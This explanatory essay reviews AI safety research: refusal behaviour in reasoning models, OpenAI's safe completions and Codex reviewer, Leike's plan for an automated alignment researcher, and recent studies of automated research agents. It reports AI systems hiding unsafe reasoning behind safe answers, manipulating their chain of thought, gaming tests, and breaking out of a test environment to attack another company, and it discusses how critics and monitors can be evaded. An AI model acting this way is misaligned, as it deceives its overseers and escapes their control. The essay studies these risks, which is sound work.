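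Another result casts doubt on how much the deliberation affects a model's decision to refuse. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied four open reasoning models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A simple classifier used a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning to predict whether the model would refuse, with 76% to 88% accuracy on a measure where guessing gives 50%. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. When the text swung between refusing and complying, the swing had no significant effect on the final answer in 71% to 92% of cases.

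Ri and colleagues acknowledge that a model can reasonably decide early when a request is plainly harmful or plainly harmless. But turning the reasoning on didn't make any of the four models better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. If this also holds for much larger models, which they did not test, the training may mainly teach models to recognize quickly whether a request is harmful, with much of the visible reasoning added afterwards. People who read the reasoning to check why a model refused would then learn less than they think.

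Scoring only the final answer may add to this problem. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that this can leave unsafe reasoning in place behind a safe answer, and proposes rewarding safe reasoning as well. OpenAI avoids that kind of pressure for fear of teaching models to hide their reasoning, so either choice carries a risk.

### From refusals to safe completions

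A model that must either comply or refuse has to guess what the user intends. OpenAI's o3, trained with deliberative alignment, gave full technical details in response to a question about igniting a firework material from a distance, but refused a slightly more suspicious wording of the same request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) therefore changed the reward to depend on what the answer contains. OpenAI used this approach for GPT-5.

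Two reward models read the prompt and the final answer. One scores safety against the specification (s) and the other scores helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is h × s. A useful explanation that leaves out dangerous details might score 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, while a bare refusal gets 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and a complete but dangerous answer gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 (again with invented numbers). Because the scores are multiplied, an answer with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however helpful it is. In the rule-based sum, a high enough helpfulness score could in principle outweigh a safety penalty.

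Yuan and colleagues tested the change on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. According to AI graders, GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. On a separate set of biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the researchers also trained two models that were identical except that one used safe completions. That model was again safer on ambiguous requests. It was also more helpful overall and about as safe on malicious requests.

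### Errors that the grader shares

In deliberative alignment and safe completions, no person judges the safety of individual answers during training. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Deliberative Alignment* that the model then judges its own outputs, so any mistake in the initial set-up will become fixed and grow. BlueDot Impact similarly warns that people would be unable to intervene as errors compound. Lu and colleagues found that models gain least from checking their own answers, which gives these concerns some support, although the finding is about problem-solving rather than safety rules.

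People can check the finished model, as Yuan and colleagues did. They recruited outside reviewers to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five people judging each comparison. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy, so they couldn't repeat the graders' reading of it. They judged 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of cases and o3 in 32%. Human judgement can also shape a grader before it is used. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that applies written policies, by rewarding it for matching correct human judgements.

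The review is good evidence that the graders had not drifted far from what people consider safe. It is weaker evidence about particular answers, because people and graders can agree on which model is better and still disagree about many of its replies. Thezvi accepts that people check the results, but expects them to catch roughly the same problems as existing methods. That seems right. Most people can tell whether an answer explains how to commit a crime, so a later check works fairly well for refusals. The same check would be much less reassuring for long programs or research, where people struggle to judge the result.

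### A code reviewer for people

OpenAI has also continued to build critics. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, December 2025) describes a reviewer for Codex, the company's coding agent. The reviewer comments on pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), and the person who proposed the change decides what to do about each comment.

Unlike CriticGPT, the new reviewer can search the whole project and run code to check a possible problem. When GPT-5 was given only the changed lines, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. Access to the project and the ability to run code helped it catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms. Training specifically for code review improved the results further.

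Trębacz and colleagues put precision before recall because developers stop using a tool that keeps interrupting them for nothing. They want comments that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm does harm equal to losing another ten. A comment that is 80% likely to be right about a bug whose fix would save an hour is worth 0.8 × 60 − 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 41 minutes. A comment that is 95% likely to be right about a typo whose fix would save two minutes is worth 0.95 × 2 − 5 − 0.05 × 10 = −3.6 minutes. The reviewer should leave out the typo comment even though it is probably correct.

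Setting the value to zero gives the lowest probability at which a comment is worth making:

(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (cost saved + cost of a false alarm).

With the same figures, that threshold is about 21% for the bug that would take an hour and 75% for one that would take ten minutes. Under this formula, a serious enough bug therefore justifies a fairly speculative warning. Developers can also use written instructions to make the reviewer more or less cautious.

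By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. It commented on 36% of those written entirely by Codex, and 46% of these comments led to a code change. For pull requests written by people, 53% of its comments did. These rates are encouraging, since people are free to ignore the tool. But they don't measure accuracy, because an author may accept a mistaken comment, and they don't count the bugs the reviewer missed.

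The lower figure for AI-written code matters because the same underlying model writes and reviews it. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer caught a large share of the serious ones with far less computation than it took to write the code. But when the researchers reduced the reviewer's computation, its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both so far, but acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure whether the model is learning to get around its own checks.

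### Why OpenAI keeps graders and reviewers apart

Codex also has graders that check its code during training. Trębacz and colleagues advise against using one model as both grader and reviewer because errors have different consequences in the two jobs. A grader can be oversensitive, since its false alarms don't interrupt anybody, and OpenAI wants it to catch as many mistakes as possible. It can also have extra information about the task. A reviewer has to infer what the developer wanted from code that may come with incomplete instructions, and every false alarm reduces the developer's trust in it.

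If one model were shared, a code-writing model trained to score well with the grader could also pick up habits, such as excessive caution, that might make both the code and the reviews worse. OpenAI therefore trains reviewing for people as a separate task and monitors how well the reviewer grades Codex's own code.

Even a separate reviewer can replace human judgement if people stop checking the code themselves. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams may treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. They report that fewer accepted changes now need bug fixes later. This suggests that the reviewer catches real errors, but it doesn't show whether developers still check as carefully as before. OpenAI has since deliberately handed some decisions to a model, which now decides many approvals that Codex users used to give, as Trębacz, Arnesen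 and colleagues announced in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026).

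## The automated alignment researcher that the critics were meant to help build

The Codex reviewer is a product for developers, but OpenAI built its first critics as part of a plan to have AI take over alignment research. The plan's main advocate was Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work and co-wrote both critic papers. Under this plan, people would mainly check the research instead of doing most of it.

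### Why automate the research?

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with two colleagues, proposed training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate AI, and eventually training them to do alignment research. Nobody knew of an alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and the three thought finding one was probably very hard. They wanted instead to build a system that could make faster and better progress on the problem than people can.

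Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, calls such a system a "minimal viable product", a business term for the simplest version of a product that is still useful. He expected it to be easier to align than a general-purpose AI because its job is narrow. It wouldn't need internet access, long-term goals or much knowledge of biology or society. It could also be slow and expensive. Making a system safer often makes it less capable or more expensive, which researchers call an alignment tax, and a higher tax is acceptable for a research system used in-house than for a chatbot that competes for customers. People also wouldn't have to trust the system completely, because they would discard any work they couldn't rigorously evaluate.

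The plan therefore depends on research being easier to check than to produce. Leike's evidence includes peer review at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Writing a paper takes at least 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet two committees judging the same papers agreed on 77% of decisions. Chance could account for much of that agreement, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Two committees can also agree because they make the same mistake.

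The cost of checking also limits how much automation can achieve. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview by Daniel Filan in 2023, Leike said he wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research. If AI does a fraction f of the work and takes up none of the researchers' time, each researcher's output rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − f),

which is 100 for 99% and 1,000 for 99.9%. But checking is part of the work that remains. At 12 hours of review for every 1,000 hours of research, people who reviewed everything themselves could increase their output at most 83 times. To go further, they would have to leave some work unchecked or let AI do some of the checking.

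### What critics would contribute

Leike expected automated researchers to do as much work as millions of people. Nobody could review all of that work in detail, so RLHF alone couldn't train them. Critics were the simplest way to improve the training signal, and recursive reward modelling would then extend it to harder work.

The 2022 summary critic made Leike much more optimistic, because a model that was not superhuman had helped people considerably on a task they already found easy. He was also encouraged that the gap between detecting a flaw and stating it was small, although it worried him that the gap didn't shrink in larger models. He reasoned that if a model states the flaws it can detect, one copy would presumably report sabotage that another copy had hidden in code. The CriticGPT experiments later weakened this reasoning by showing that detectors can miss bugs that critics find.

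Filan also warned that if people reward critiques that merely sound right, they may train a critic that persuades them of false problems, and then rely on it when they train the next one. Leike agreed that this was a serious concern and wanted to measure it, for example by deliberately training a deceptive model and seeing whether people with AI help would catch it. He also described a preliminary test in which people who couldn't program used an AI assistant to look for problems in code, but didn't know what to ask. This kind of help seems to extend a rater's expertise more than it replaces missing expertise.

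### The Superalignment plan

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist. It had four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The team would first build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, in three steps:

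1. **Develop a training method that scales.** AI would help people evaluate other AI systems, and the team would study how training on tasks people can supervise carries over to tasks they can't.
2. **Validate the resulting model.** Automated searches would look for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
3. **Stress-test the whole process.** The team would deliberately train misaligned models and confirm that its methods detected the worst kinds of misalignment.

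Validation matters because a system could do good research just to appear trustworthy. Leike told Filan that the team would keep its validation methods out of training so that they provided an independent check. For the stress tests, he suggested harmless stand-ins for dangerous goals, such as secretly running a command that does nothing.

Leike wanted to know within two years which alignment techniques to use, and to have the automated researcher mostly finished within three. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had already secured, including hardware on order. The team had only about 20 people, because AI was eventually supposed to do most of the work. Leike put the chance that some version of the plan would succeed at 85%, up from 60% a year earlier. A play-money prediction market put it at 15%, but that was for success within the four years. The team had already tried GPT-4 on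 alignment research and found that it wasn't smart enough to help much.

### Could the researcher itself be dangerous?

In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Thezvi welcomed the resources but didn't see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem any easier. OpenAI had acknowledged in 2022 that even the least capable models that could help with alignment might be too dangerous if not properly aligned. Filan explained that the danger arises because a good alignment researcher has to be creative, plan towards a goal and understand how AI systems go wrong, and a system with those abilities could also deceive the people using it.

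Leike replied that only experiments could show whether models become useful or dangerous first. Developers could measure how well a model helps with research and compare that with its ability to do harm, for example by copying itself out of the company's computers. He also proposed dividing research into small tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment for a finished paper. People would judge each suggestion immediately, so training wouldn't reward the model for pursuing results years away. Filan objected that choosing a good experiment requires thinking about the whole project. Leike thought developers could describe the larger goal in the prompt without training the model to pursue it over years.

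Events in 2026 support the objection. In July, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that a swarm of the company's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Leike's 2022 essay envisaged a system that didn't need to run arbitrary code or have much freedom to act. The agents that now help with research are useful, but they run code routinely, and OpenAI can't assume they are safe.

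### Arguments with hidden flaws

Some false arguments are hard for anyone to refute. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem and first described it in work on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Suppose an argument has 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is false. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the false one. An honest opponent may detect that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to say where the argument fails. A critic would likewise detect a flaw without being able to state it.

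In an example Leike discusses, a quick statistical test can show that a large number is not prime without finding a divisor. An opponent who has to name a divisor may therefore lose to someone who falsely claims that the number is prime. Leike answers that people can learn how the test works and accept its result as evidence. If a model has only an intuition that it can't support, a critic can point out the missing evidence and people can reject the work. This means losing some correct work, but he thought alignment research could tolerate that. He didn't expect the problem to block automated alignment research any time soon.

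His answer works when the evidence is visibly missing, but it is less convincing for the 1,000-step argument, where every step appears to have support and the critic has nothing specific to object to.

### Compute for alignment, and the end of the team

Much alignment research is ordinary machine-learning work, so a system that automates it could also speed up the development of more capable AI. Leike replied that developers would automate machine-learning research anyway. He added that once research depended more on computing power than on scarce experts, a company could easily move resources to alignment whenever its methods fell short.

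Half a dozen people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team told Fortune (2024) that it never received the computing power the company had pledged. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike said publicly that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had come second to products.

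Leike then joined Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, to continue this work. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that the problem "increasingly looks solvable" and that an automated alignment researcher is "in sight". Claude now writes almost all of Anthropic's research code and can run many standard experiments mostly on its own. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would rather give up 10–25% of their staff than lose their AI tools.

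Leike also reports little progress on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard for a right answer, although his team's scalable oversight work focused on them for much of 2025. These are the tasks people most need help judging. He no longer considers this progress essential, because researchers can already measure success in many areas of alignment, and AI systems could make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting experiments. In 2022 he expected better human evaluation to make automated research possible, but by 2026 he expected automatic measurements to provide much of the evaluation it needs.

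### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI now aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This goal is broader than Superalignment's, since the system would work on making AI more capable as well as on aligning it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by September 2026 the company had met an intermediate goal of building an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

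By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures how long the agents ran, not how much useful research they produced, though Kahn describes it as more than three days of research output. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities and judged the results.

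OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach AI that fully automates its own improvement and remains aligned. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned that companies can rely less and less on reading a model's chain of thought to check what the model is doing. The newest models can manipulate their chain of thought, and they can sometimes complete complex tasks without writing one.

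### Automated researchers at work

Anthropic's fellowship programme has produced a direct test of automated alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten known problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks.

Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and described it in a short paper. It then trained a small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program tested the model and posted the result to a leaderboard, so the agents could build on one another's ideas.

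The score for each safety test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − original score) ÷ (1 − original score).

For example, raising one test score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to a perfect 1, and raising another from 0.5 to 0.6 closes a fifth of its gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five tests. For the two tests here, it is √(0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.32. A method that left any test at or below its original score got zero overall, so an agent couldn't succeed by excelling on one test and ignoring the rest.

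The researchers expected the agents to look for shortcuts. The agents never saw the test questions, and another Claude model read their code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's behaviour. Methods were also disqualified if they clearly damaged the trained model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a test the agents hadn't known about. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others, so the result depended on people assembling a varied set of tests.

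The comparison with human researchers is less conclusive. The team collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that these ideas covered. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. But people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of so many noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest.

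In a fairer comparison, 30 runs started from human ideas, and in another 30 the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, so the agents apparently didn't need an expert to tell them where to start on problems like these.

The researchers chose these problems because human labour was slowing progress and public tests could measure success. Relying on tests also meant that an agent couldn't get a mistaken method accepted by persuading a reviewer. However, some of the tests used a language model to grade answers, which makes them less objective than this reasoning suggests. The fuller version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), cautions that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The team also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on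 other tasks.

### When nobody notices the error

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, make the argument for sticking to measurable problems in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They focus on research tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. On such tasks, even AI systems that aren't trying to sabotage anything could make mistakes that nobody catches. Developers might then release a dangerous system that they believe is safe.

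One such task is judging how much test results show about a powerful AI. Developers can't safely give the AI a chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models.

Another is combining the evidence. Suppose each of three tests has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests fail independently, all three will miss it 0.1% of the time. If they all depend on the same mistaken assumption, they could all miss it 10% of the time, a hundred times as often. So the overall conclusion could be badly wrong even if every individual result is correct.

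Human researchers make these mistakes too, and Leike had argued that if nobody could evaluate alignment research, human work would have the same problem. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI research to be worse. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice but leaves the ones they miss. AI systems also make unfamiliar mistakes, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, whereas independent research groups can correct one another. In other sciences, many errors eventually come to light when an experiment or a product fails, but with a powerful misaligned AI that could happen too late.

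Leike argued in 2026 that people will be able to understand the work of a human-level automated alignment researcher because it is in their own field. This is plausible for a single experiment, but harder to believe for a safety assessment that draws on thousands of them, especially since even apparently routine work involves many small judgements about what to test and how to interpret the results.

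Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. Developers could train AI on tasks that people can judge and learn to predict how well that training carries over to tasks they can't, or improve human judgement through scalable oversight. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing oversight methods are enough, because none combines evidence with related errors well. If each result is sound but the error lies in how much weight they are given together, a critic may have no faulty passage to quote.
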